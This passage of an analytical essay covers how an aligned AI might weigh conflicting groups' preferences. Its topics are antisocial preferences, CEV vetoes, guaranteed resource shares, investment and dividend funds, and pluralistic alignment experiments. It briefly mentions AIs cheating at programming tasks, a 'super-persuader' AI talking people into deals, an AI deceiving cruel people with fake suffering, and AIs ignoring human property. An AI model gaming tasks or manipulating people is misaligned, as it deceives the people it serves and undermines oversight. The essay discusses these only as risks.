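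Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, among which he lists resentment, because he thinks our duties to others rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, Harsanyi writes, but "not with his whole personality". He admits that nobody has found a clear general test for legitimate interests. Resentment shows the difficulty, because enslaved people resent their owners and few would want an AI to ignore that.

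Harsanyi cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view. Smart imagined a universe whose only conscious being is a sadist, delighted by the false belief that others are in torment. He thought it better for this being to be happy than sad. His example suggests that an AI could satisfy cruel people by showing them convincing scenes of suffering that have no victims. Some might accept these scenes knowing they were fake, as people accept violent films. Those who insist on real victims would be satisfied only if the AI deceived them, and the bargain would then depend on their not discovering the lie.

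Dworkin reaches a conclusion like Harsanyi's with a different argument. Suppose a government tries to satisfy as many preferences as it can, counting everyone's equally. One citizen is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. If the government tries to satisfy him, it promotes a view that contradicts its only reason for considering his preference, which is that everyone counts equally. Dworkin thinks the same is true of kinder preferences. If many people adore Sarah and want her preferences to count double, a government that gave weight to that wish would no longer be treating her neighbours as her equals.

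The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring Sarah's admirers would undercount them. Dworkin answered that Hart would have a point if the admirers were voting, because a person who casts her only vote for Sarah has none left for herself. But someone who reports an extra preference gives up nothing and gains influence.

An AI aligned to the sum of everyone's preferences would give extra influence to people with strong opinions about others, as Dworkin feared. If each faction instead had a fixed share of resources, Hart's objection would be stronger, because a faction that spent its share on Sarah would have less for itself. But a fixed share of votes doesn't guarantee this tradeoff. In the parliamentary version of CEV, the fanatics gain from their hatred without giving up anything else they want.

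An AI that ignored all preferences about other people would go too far. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what others do or get. Wanting strangers to be free from hunger is an external preference. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng 1999) would exclude even pure concern for other people's welfare, because including it counts their welfare more than once. But animal welfarists and many utilitarians care mostly about others, so this rule would leave them with little worth bargaining for. It would also remove the only protection animals have under CEV, which is that some people care about them.

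A cruel group might still have a reason to sabotage AI that protects everyone, depending on what else the group wants. Suppose it values an empty world at 0, its own members' safety and prosperity add 0.6, and the happiness of heretics subtracts 0.3. AI that protects everyone is then worth 0.3 to the group, so it has no reason to wreck alignment and let everyone die, though it might be tempted by a long delay worth 0.5. If the heretics' happiness subtracted 0.7 instead, AI would be worth −0.1, and the group would prefer an empty world. The designers could offer its members more comfort, but they couldn't reduce the 0.7 without hurting the heretics.

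### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own remedy is for an AI to count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. This rule would protect everyone whose wishes the AI was serving. If it stopped the fanatics' delegates from voting for hell, the others would no longer have to make concessions to them to prevent that outcome. If the worst a winning fanatic could do were to leave the others with nothing, each of the others would expect 0.99 from the lottery and would give up very little to avoid it.

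Cederborg argues that an AI can't follow this rule and also do whatever a group wants. Suppose Dave enjoys cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to stop enjoying it. Dave and the others agree about everything else, feel equally strongly, and have no views about autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while an AI that gave him real influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. If the man wants to upload his mind to a computer and discard his body, serving him well means killing all his cells.

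The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but it doesn't show that designers have to abandon collective choice. Many constitutions let a majority decide most things but prevent it from overriding certain rights. Cederborg would reply, correctly, that an AI with such limits no longer simply does what a group wants, but few of the people the limits protect would object.

The rule is hard to apply. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that burning a heretic will save her soul, and he could call this concern for her well-being. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the rule to exclude this. But common sense about souls differs between a believer and an atheist, so somebody would have to decide what well-being means, and the inquisitor would feel excluded by that decision.

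Motives can also be mixed. Dworkin discusses people who object to pornographic posters partly because of how they want their own lives and streets to be, and partly because they despise those who buy pornography. He doubts that our vocabulary for motives is precise enough to separate the two. A superintelligent AI might know far more about the person, but it would still need a definition of the motive it was looking for. Dworkin would allow restrictions on public display as long as they don't seriously harm the people who want the pornography. An AI could similarly give mixed preferences weight only in small matters.

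The rule doesn't protect people from indifference either. A faction that wanted every planet for its temples might let outsiders starve without having any preference about them. Cederborg says some influence of this kind is necessary for safety but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

### A veto for contributors

Yudkowsky's proposal for CEV has a different safeguard. The AI works out from the contributors' extrapolated wishes whether they would vote yes or no on the result. If they would vote no, the AI repeats the calculation without the parts of people that would disregard everybody else, then works out the vote again. If the answer is still no, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider.

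Arbital adds a rule against strategic behavior. When the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, it excludes any concern about the coming vote, so nobody can adjust their demands to get past it. The contributors may reject the first result only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not because they expect to prefer the second.

The veto would probably stop a hell that the contributors hated, but they could still approve one that they didn't mind. If they were comfortable with slavery, for example, the veto would not help future slaves.

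The second calculation may also favor cruel people over selfish ones. It removes the parts of people that would ignore others, but the inquisitor thinks about the heretic constantly, so he might pass the test while a merely selfish man failed it. A faction that expected the contributors to throw out its central aim would also know that its equal weight was conditional. It might try to block the project before the first vote, especially if it thought the contributors were no better than itself.

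### Shares with limits on use

Designers could instead give each faction a share of resources and restrict what it may do with them. The rules might forbid torture and attacks on outsiders, and guarantee every member the right to leave. The statue-building sect would lose nothing. A harsh community would keep its rituals, clothes and leaders, but would have to persuade its adult members to stay. People who wanted outsiders to suffer would get land, homes and medicine like anyone else, but no help in hurting outsiders.

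Without such limits, separating the factions would not prevent a disaster. A cruel 1% could fill its galaxies with minds created to suffer, which could outweigh everything good in the other 99%. Carrying out threats could do the same.

Limits on what groups may do still leave a group with a reason for sabotage if they forbid what it wants most. For example, a community's elders might expect half their followers to leave as soon as they could, and would compare that outcome with what they could get by delaying AI. The designers could reduce the temptation by guaranteeing that the community would keep its land and its share even if many people left. But they couldn't let the elders force followers to stay without sacrificing those followers' freedom for everyone else's safety.

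The limits would also protect a group from people who find it repugnant. If the agreement listed the few things that nobody may do, an unpopular group that avoided them would be safe from a later vote to abolish it. Even a harsh community would benefit, since it probably has enemies who want to restrict it much more than the agreement would. But the list would have to be short and hard to change, or each group would fear that its own customs would be banned next.

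### Children and created minds

A right to leave does little for a five-year-old, or for an adult who has never heard of anywhere else to go. Suppose a religious community agrees to let its members leave but insists that no AI may ever teach its children. The parents may regard this as the most important clause in the agreement. Though free to leave, their children could then grow up unable to read and convinced that outsiders are demons.

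Courts already face a milder version of this conflict. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the court should ask what the children wanted. A bargain could let such parents keep most of what they care about and still require that every child learn to read, know that she may leave, and have someone outside the community to go to. These requirements would protect the children, who never agreed to give up their own futures to keep the peace. Some parents would resent even these requirements, but they would have less reason for sabotage than if an AI took over their children's education.

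Minds that a faction creates are in a worse position, because the faction can decide what they want. It could build servants who love obeying, or victims who sincerely approve of their own suffering. A right to leave wouldn't protect a mind designed never to want to leave. Cederborg's rule might not protect such minds either. As he states it, it covers only the people whose wishes the AI is serving, who wouldn't include minds that don't exist yet. Even if the designers extended it to new minds, it would permit the suffering of a victim built to approve of it.

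Protecting created minds therefore requires a limit that doesn't depend on their consent, such as a ban on creating minds that will suffer severely. The designers would be imposing their own view of which minds can suffer and how much suffering is too much, and they might mistakenly forbid a harmless ritual or overlook an unfamiliar kind of pain. Still, nearly every group could get almost everything it wanted without creating minds that suffer severely. If a group would rather see alignment fail than accept this limit, the others shouldn't give in to its demand, and they would have to rely on security to stop it from sabotaging alignment.

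## Would a guaranteed share of future resources be enough?

Giving a group a share of future resources is different from giving it a say in an AI's values. With a share, a religious community could build monasteries on its own planets and run them as it liked, within whatever limits apply to everyone, but it would have no influence over other people's planets. If it instead had a say in the AI's values, it might persuade the others to forbid artificial minds everywhere, or it might lose the vote and get nothing.

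Shares are easier to negotiate in one respect, because groups can divide resources without agreeing about religion or the treatment of animals. Shares of what aligned AI produces also give their holders some reason to want alignment to succeed, because the shares are worthless if it fails.

### How large would the share have to be?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, cites a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg for its figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. Divided equally among the roughly 8 billion people alive, that is about half a galaxy each. Nobody could use most of these galaxies for a very long time, and other civilisations may already have claimed some of them.

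Suppose a group would get everything if it won a fight for control of AI and nothing if it lost. It should accept any guaranteed share that it values at least as highly as that gamble. If its chance of winning is 10% and its values are linear, it needs 10% of all resources, or 400 million galaxies. If it values a share at the share's square root, it needs only 1%, because √0.01 = 0.1. The last column of the table is for the even more easily satisfied group from earlier, which values a share *s* at *s*/(*s* + 0.001).

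| Chance of winning everything | Share needed, linear values | Share needed, square-root values | Share needed, very easily satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

These figures are simplified reservation shares, since they ignore losses from fighting and anything the group might like about a future run by its rivals. The risk that a fight ends in misaligned AI lowers these shares. If it cut the group's chance of winning from 10% to 8%, the linear group would settle for 8% and the square-root group for 0.64%. Overconfidence raises them. A group that believes its chance is 20% when it is 10% will demand twice as much if its values are linear, and four times as much if they follow the square root.

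Some people who seem easy to satisfy may not be. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that matter and energy eventually run out, so a small share limits how long a civilisation can last and how far the minds in it can grow. A tiny share is enough for a comfortable century, but someone who wants to live for as long as physics allows could always use more.

### Whom would a share not satisfy?

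Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that values with little support should still get a small share of a very rich future if that would satisfy them. They limit this to values that compete with others only for resources and face no direct opposition. Many of the groups most likely to resist an AI project hold values that don't meet these conditions.

Some groups care about what others do with their shares. Suppose the square-root group with a 10% chance of winning also hates how outsiders live, and the harm it sees grows in proportion to what they own. If outsiders owned everything, that would be five times as bad for the group as owning everything itself would be good. The group then needs a share of nearly 7% instead of 1%, because a small share still gives it much of what it wants for itself but leaves almost everything else to people whose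 conduct it hates. The more it objects to how outsiders live, the closer the share it needs gets to the 10% that a linear group would need.

A group that wants a practice ended everywhere might reject any share, however large. If it cares only about whether factory farming exists, owning 99% of the galaxies is worth nothing to it while a few farms survive in the rest. It would prefer a 10% chance of taking control and closing every farm. Such a group needs a rule that applies to everyone, so it needs either a say in setting that rule or for others to already agree with it.

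Wealth may reduce factory farming, because many people accept it only to get cheap meat. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals. In a poor society the planner allows factory farms, but once society is rich enough, even slight concern for animals justifies the cost of restricting them. Technology could also provide meat without animals. Neither wealth nor technology would help a group that wanted to end blasphemy in the same way, because people don't blaspheme for economic reasons.

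A guaranteed share may also fail to satisfy groups that care about status. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) writes that 1,000 galaxies, or even "a paltry 10 solar systems", would satisfy most personal wants many times over, except for wants that depend on having more than other people. If two states each insist on being at least as powerful as the other, they have to split their resources equally, whether they have ten planets or ten million galaxies, and if each insists on being stronger, no split will satisfy both.

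States may also refuse to depend on a foreign company. Bostrom thinks China might pursue its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American AI companies and was reasonably confident that the United States would respect its property. The American government could still refuse to sell the most capable systems abroad, and a large lead in economic growth would probably become a military lead, which dividends wouldn't protect China from. Bostrom expects foreign shareholdings to make a rival's project somewhat less urgent, and suggests that governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts.

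Most individuals are probably easier to reassure than states. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. For them, some inalienable rights and a modest share might be enough.

### Benefits for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone exposed to the risk of superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, should get some of the benefit if it goes well. They don't propose a particular fund or tax. The money would come from the growth that superintelligence produced, so payments would begin only after it had succeeded.

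In one of their examples, 5% of the world's output pays for excellent healthcare and an income of $40,000 a year for every person. For 5% to be enough, the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, which takes about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that after human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month.

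In such a rich world, they argue, it matters most that nobody gets zero. If a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its income, going from 0% to 0.1% would matter far more than going from 1% to 10%. This argument is persuasive for satiable groups, but a linear group with a 10% chance of winning everything would need a guaranteed 10% to give up that chance, a hundred times more than 0.1%.

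People might receive this much without any guarantee. Bostrom calculates that one person with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them, and thinks at least one major AI investor is probably that generous. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is less hopeful about AI. Leaving Earth its sliver of sunlight might take as small a share of a superintelligent AI's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Another reader replies that people do spend something on saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. Both readers could be right, because donors choose whom to save, so a group that fears being left out has good reason to want a guarantee.

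A *windfall clause* is a contractual guarantee by AI companies to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold. The beneficiaries named in the contract would get nothing until a company that signed it passed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% of world output, which is $1 trillion if world output is $100 trillion a year, and companies must give away half of any profit above it. A company that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would give away $1 trillion, or about $125 for each person on Earth.

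Signing may seem cheap to a company that doubts it will ever make so much money. But the clause wouldn't bind companies that hadn't signed, and it wouldn't by itself give the recipients any control over the AI.

### Buying a share now

Bostrom's *open global investment* model would let people invest in AGI before it exists. One or more companies, perhaps American, would sell shares to individuals, funds and governments around the world, including rival states, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Investors would receive profits in proportion to their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them.

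One reason Bostrom gives for letting a foreign power invest in another country's AI project is that it could do so instead of racing against the project or resorting to "desperate acts of sabotage". He also thinks shares in real companies might calm people better than a promise of distant galaxies, because investors could watch their share price rise, while the promise may not seem realistic when the outcome is still in doubt.

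The shares would carry votes, but not necessarily equally. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000, although he would like both kinds to have many owners. If the public held 900 million ordinary shares and the founders held a million shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would control 53% of the votes with only 0.1% of the shares. A group could therefore own a large part of the profits and have almost no say in what the AI was for.

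People without savings can't buy any shares. Bostrom acknowledges that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares stock ownership with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and the other 95.8% of humanity had none.

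By this measure open investment is less unequal than an American government project, but a poor farmer in Malawi might own nothing under either. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares for people like him. Taxes on the profits would also pay for public services.

The hypothetical faith with 80 million followers has 1% of the world's people but only 0.2% of its wealth. If everyone invested in AI in proportion to their wealth, the faith would own 0.2% of the AI companies, which might eventually give it 0.2% of all resources. If the value it placed on resources grew with their square root, that share would be as good as a 4.5% chance of controlling everything, so it might be satisfied. If the value grew linearly, the share would be no better than a 0.2% chance.

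### Funds for citizens

In 2026, politicians and companies proposed several public funds that could give people a stake in AI even if they had no savings. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest, under which the biggest American AI companies would hand over half of their shares to a publicly owned fund (Financial Express, *50% tax on AI companies?*).

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) values those shares at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 for each of 340 million Americans, and if the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each would receive roughly $800. Sanders's fund would also give the government a say in the companies' decisions, because he wants the public to use its stake to block harmful ones. Cameron opposes the idea, partly because AI companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds.

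OpenAI made a vaguer proposal in a policy paper. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* criticises it for making people's welfare depend on the booms and busts of the technology industry. Diamandis (2026) reports in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* explains how such a fund could work.

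| Fund | Who would benefit | When | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Americans | After a single transfer of shares | Owners of the largest American AI companies |
| OpenAI | Every citizen, perhaps through direct payments | No date set | Governments and companies would decide together |
| Anthropic | Charities or particular groups of people | After stockholders approve | Anthropic's stockholders |
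| National AI Dividend Fund | British people, perhaps through savings accounts for the young | Gradually, over many years | Companies that profit from public data, investment or infrastructure |

The company gifts are small compared with what people earn. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Elon Musk said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX, his space and AI company, in 2027. Diamandis calculates that this gift and Anthropic's fund would together be worth about two days of America's pay. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) adds that Anthropic's fund would shrink if the company's share price fell.

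A public fund might also make AI less safe if the government became reluctant to regulate companies it partly owned. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against several dangers, including regulation.

These proposals mostly respond to widespread worries about jobs and inequality. In British polling cited by Progress, only 7% of people believed the economic benefits of AI would be fairly shared. But national funds pay only citizens, so Sanders's fund would offer nothing to a religious movement in Pakistan or to the Chinese government, however much either feared American AI. Other countries could set up their own funds, and Malaysia's government is studying the idea. According to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, the government hasn't said who would qualify or how it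 would pay for the fund. A country with no large AI companies would have much less to distribute.

### Would property survive superintelligence?

A share is worth having only if someone enforces ownership. Sceptics point out that property rights are entries in government databases, backed by force, and that a superintelligent AI would be stronger than any government. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but the better-armed Spanish took it. Several AIs might respect each other's property but not humans' property. Even a kind AI might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

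An AI might also formally respect property rights while persuading people to sign theirs away. Bostrom and colleagues worry about such a "super-persuader", which could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if she had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the deal.

Defenders of shares reply that property could survive if alignment succeeded in a fairly modest way. An AI might follow its developer's written rules, which could tell it to serve customers well and obey the law. Most of the people in charge of those rules would be rich and would want to keep their property. An executive who secretly rewrote the rules to serve himself would need many employees to help him or stay silent.

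The sceptics answer that he could fill the important posts with loyal people first, or that a whole company might rewrite the rules in its favour. They also doubt that AIs have absorbed their rules, since some have cheated at programming tasks. The defenders have described a believable way for property to survive but haven't shown that it is likely.

Misaligned AI would take away both a group's promised share and anything it won by fighting, so that risk gives the group no reason to prefer a fight. Its choice does depend on the chance that property survives if alignment succeeds. Suppose that chance is 50%, and the group has a 10% chance of winning everything by force. With linear values, the group would need a promised share of 20%, compared with 10% if property were certain to survive. With square-root values, it would need 4% rather than 1%. If property had less than a 10% chance of surviving,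 even a promise of everything would be worth less to the group than the fight.

### How an expected division changes behaviour

People can respond to a division of resources long before it happens, and each rule for dividing them encourages something different:

- If owners expect to keep whatever their AIs produce, they have a reason to gain control of as many AIs as possible, even if they spend less on alignment as a result.
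- If everyone alive expects an equal share, groups have a reason to recruit members and have more children.
- If people expect an AI to use resources for whatever is best, with no special treatment for those now alive, they gain nothing by grabbing resources early. They also get no reward for helping, and those who expect to lose out have a reason to resist.
- If people expect rewards for having made the future better, they have a reason to help, though they may later use their rewards badly.

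Rewarding people for good results can also make them reckless, because nobody would be left to punish them if their project killed everyone. Suppose an engineer can lead a project that has a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of killing everyone, or can leave the job to a better team with a 15% chance of success. If the leader of a successful project gets a thousand times an ordinary share, a selfish engineer will insist on leading. Limiting the leader's reward to 1.5 times an ordinary share would remove the temptation, because a 10% chance of 1.5 shares is worth no more than a 15% chance of one.

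Open investment raises a similar concern, because the founders and early investors of AI companies could end up owning much of the future's resources even though some critics think they made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI development. Supporters of open investment reply that these people acted under the existing rules, which seldom tie profits to a person's effect on the risk of catastrophe. They would rather criticise bad conduct than confiscate property retroactively. They would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars, but not rates close to 100%.

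That is a fair defence of people who have already invested, but it doesn't address what later investors will do. A government could announce now that it will tax future gains from reckless projects, or charge developers heavy damages for near-disasters. Neither would punish anyone for what they did before the announcement.

An expected share can also discourage sabotage if saboteurs would lose it. Take the earlier group that valued failure at 0.5 and AI aligned with others at 0.2, and suppose it could lower alignment's chance of success from 70% to 60% at a loss of 0.01 to itself. If a share raises the 0.2 to 0.35, sabotage still brings a gain of 0.005. Now suppose the group has a 50% chance of being caught, and would then lose the extra 0.15 if alignment succeeded anyway. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.045, which exceeds the gain, so sabotage would leave the group worse off. But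 taking a whole community's share because of what a few members did would punish innocent people and give them a new grievance.

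## What do today's methods of pluralistic alignment offer a dissenting group?

A group that wants to end factory farming everywhere needs a say in how AI behaves as well as a share of what AI produces. Developers have begun to give people a small say, so far mostly over how chatbots answer questions. *Pluralistic alignment* means methods that make an AI reflect or serve several sets of values instead of one. A chatbot's answers matter far less than the long-run future, but researchers can test these methods now, unlike a deal about galaxies.

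### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose 6% of a country's people believe that marriage is for life, and a woman asks a chatbot whether to divorce a husband she no longer loves. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for the chatbot to take account of the country's disagreement:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
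- A *steerable* model answers from a particular outlook when someone asks it to.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population would.

An Overton-pluralistic model would mention the 6% group's view to everyone who asked, but only if the developer counted the view as reasonable. That would be a lot of exposure for a small group. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. A developer might poll people and set a minimum level of support. A 5% threshold would include the group's view, while a 10% threshold would leave it out of every answer. If the threshold is too low, the model may present fringe claims as equal to well-supported ones.

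One earlier system produced a range of views by combining a general model with smaller ones that each represented a community, and using another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly. This is simpler, but in the earlier system a community could at least examine the model meant to represent it.

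Steering would let members of the group get advice that starts from their own beliefs, which may be what they want most from an assistant. It wouldn't change the answers other people get. The developer also decides which outlooks to allow, and a model told to answer as a Catholic may give stereotyped answers.

A group may also find it hard to tell whether a steered model applies the group's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models asked to follow different organisations' policies. In one domain, the models' answers were similarly accurate even though some models followed the intended decision process much better than others. A model could therefore satisfy a religious community on every familiar question but give an answer the community didn't expect on a new one.

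A distributionally pluralistic model would give the 6% group's answer about six times in a hundred, so a member who asked for advice would nearly always get someone else's view. This kind of model seems better suited to predicting survey results than to advising people. Somebody also still has to choose the population it imitates.

Ordinary alignment training may make even those six answers disappear. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using a measure of distance that is 0 when the two match exactly. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after alignment training in one version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. Both models are old, and the researchers called their evidence initial. Other studies they cite found that trained models concentrate on a few answers where people's answers are more spread out.

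### How training weighs one group against another

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If many people's choices are pooled, the reward model has to combine their conflicting preferences into one set of scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the chatbot then follows a rule for combining preferences that nobody has openly chosen.

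*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that this hidden rule is equivalent to the *Borda count*, in which an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49, so B wins even though a majority ranks A first. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. Whoever chooses the answers that people compare can therefore affect the result, even by adding one that has no chance of winning.

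A developer can instead choose a rule openly. Suppose a child in a country with a secular majority and a religious minority asks a chatbot where her dead grandmother is now. The table shows how much each group would gain from three possible answers, compared with a refusal to answer.

| Answer | Gain to majority | Gain to minority | Average | Product | Worst-off group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
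| Secular comfort only | 12 | 2 | **7** | 24 | 2 |
| Mostly secular, with a mention of heaven | 8 | 4 | 6 | **32** | 4 |
| Equal space for both views | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | **5** |

The average favours the first answer, the product (Nash's rule) favours the second, and a rule that protects the worst-off group favours the third. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula that includes all three. If *u* is a group's gain, the chatbot should maximise

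(average of *u*^(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

where *α* measures how much the developer dislikes inequality. At 0 the formula gives the average. At 1, where the formula itself is undefined, they use the product rule, and as *α* grows without limit only the worst-off group matters. In the example, the second answer wins whenever *α* is between about 0.6 and 3.2, so a developer needn't pick exactly 1 to reach a compromise.

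The table counts the two groups equally. If the majority is four times as large and the product includes each person once, the first answer scores 12⁴ × 2 = 41,472 and the second 8⁴ × 4 = 16,384, so the first answer wins and the minority loses the mention of heaven. Only the rule for the worst-off group ignores size, so it protects a tiny faction as much as a large one, even if few people would want to protect that faction.

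The choice of rule matters less in some settings. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on problems from game theory, found that the three rules largely agreed. The main exception was the game of chicken. There, the total was often the same whether both players cooperated or only one gave way, so the rule based on the total favored neither outcome, while the other two rules chose cooperation.

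Protecting the worst-off group worked well in an early test. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trained models on the preferences of two groups that disagreed and used GPT-4 to judge the models' outputs in comparisons. When the data favored the larger group 10 to 1, a single reward model gave that group a win rate of about 55% and the smaller group 45%. Training for the worst-off group raised these rates to 57.5% and 60%. This was an easy case because the larger group lost nothing, whereas the majority in the invented example loses more than half of its gain.

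These methods depend on knowing who belongs to which group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an analysis in which even finding the policy that is best on average may require information about annotators that developers often lack. A rule designed to protect the worst-off would not protect a group that hides its values or whose members never take annotation jobs.

People could also exaggerate their preferences to get more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying, with the random-dictator lottery as its main example. This lottery can lower the average gain. If the two groups in the table were equally large, the winner of the draw would be equally likely to pick the first answer or the third, so the average gain would be 6, compared with 7 if the first answer were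 always chosen.

### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the company sought a representative sample but screened out people who showed no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had submitted confused statements in a pilot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

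Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. The researchers then merged similar ideas and rewrote them as training instructions. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), this left 75 principles, compared with 58 in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The two documents shared about half of their ideas.

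The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and a statement had to win enough support in both to be included. This rule excluded a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. In a moral trade, each side gets its way on the dispute that matters most to it. This rule tends to leave those disputes out, so each group is protected from the other's most divisive demand but gives up its own. A faction too small to appear as a separate group cannot block statements it opposes.

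Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. Users found them equally helpful and harmless, and the public model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. The two models' answers to political survey questions had a similar leaning, closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. A conservative who took part could fairly complain that the public's principles had hardly changed this leaning. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the experiment, reports relatively low polarisation, so the experiment was a fairly easy test of how to handle dissent.

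The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 lists the company and five individuals as its authors. Two of them, Amanda Askell and Jared Kaplan, had also supported the public experiment, but the company kept the final decision about the text. Since that experiment, Anthropic has consulted many more people, but about their opinions rather than particular rules. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. The company learned what worries people, but the survey gave them no vote on what Claude does.

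For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

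Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, including clearer wording, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase, an AI news site, reports that participants favoured allowing tailored political content, which OpenAI refused, and erotica for adults, which it deferred. OpenAI says that participants judged single answers and didn't consider wider dangers, such as mass political persuasion. That may be a good reason to refuse, but OpenAI alone decided whether it was good enough.

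The process also gave dissenters little help, because OpenAI looked for preferences that people shared across the crowd. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tried to record disagreements too. *CoVal* published two sets of criteria drawn from the same participants' views. The full set keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core set keeps up to four compatible criteria per request that people rated highly. Its creators admit that the core set often reflects the biases of dominant views among the participants.

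One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion was that the chatbot explain the Islamic context, and another was that it leave out religious commentary. The core set contained neither, but it kept a criterion that the chatbot mention the effects on gender equality. A Muslim participant who thought the religious context was essential would find that view in the full set but not in the core set.

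The researchers then used these criteria to score new answers. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, but predicted an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time. A chatbot trained on such scores might therefore disappoint many people in the crowd, even if its answers ranked well with the crowd as a whole.

### Norms that opponents could agree to

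In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should stop trying to add up everyone's preferences. They propose that people who disagree negotiate standards suited to the job of each kind of AI. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, while a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. This approach is *contractualist*, meaning that it justifies rules by the agreement of the people they affect.

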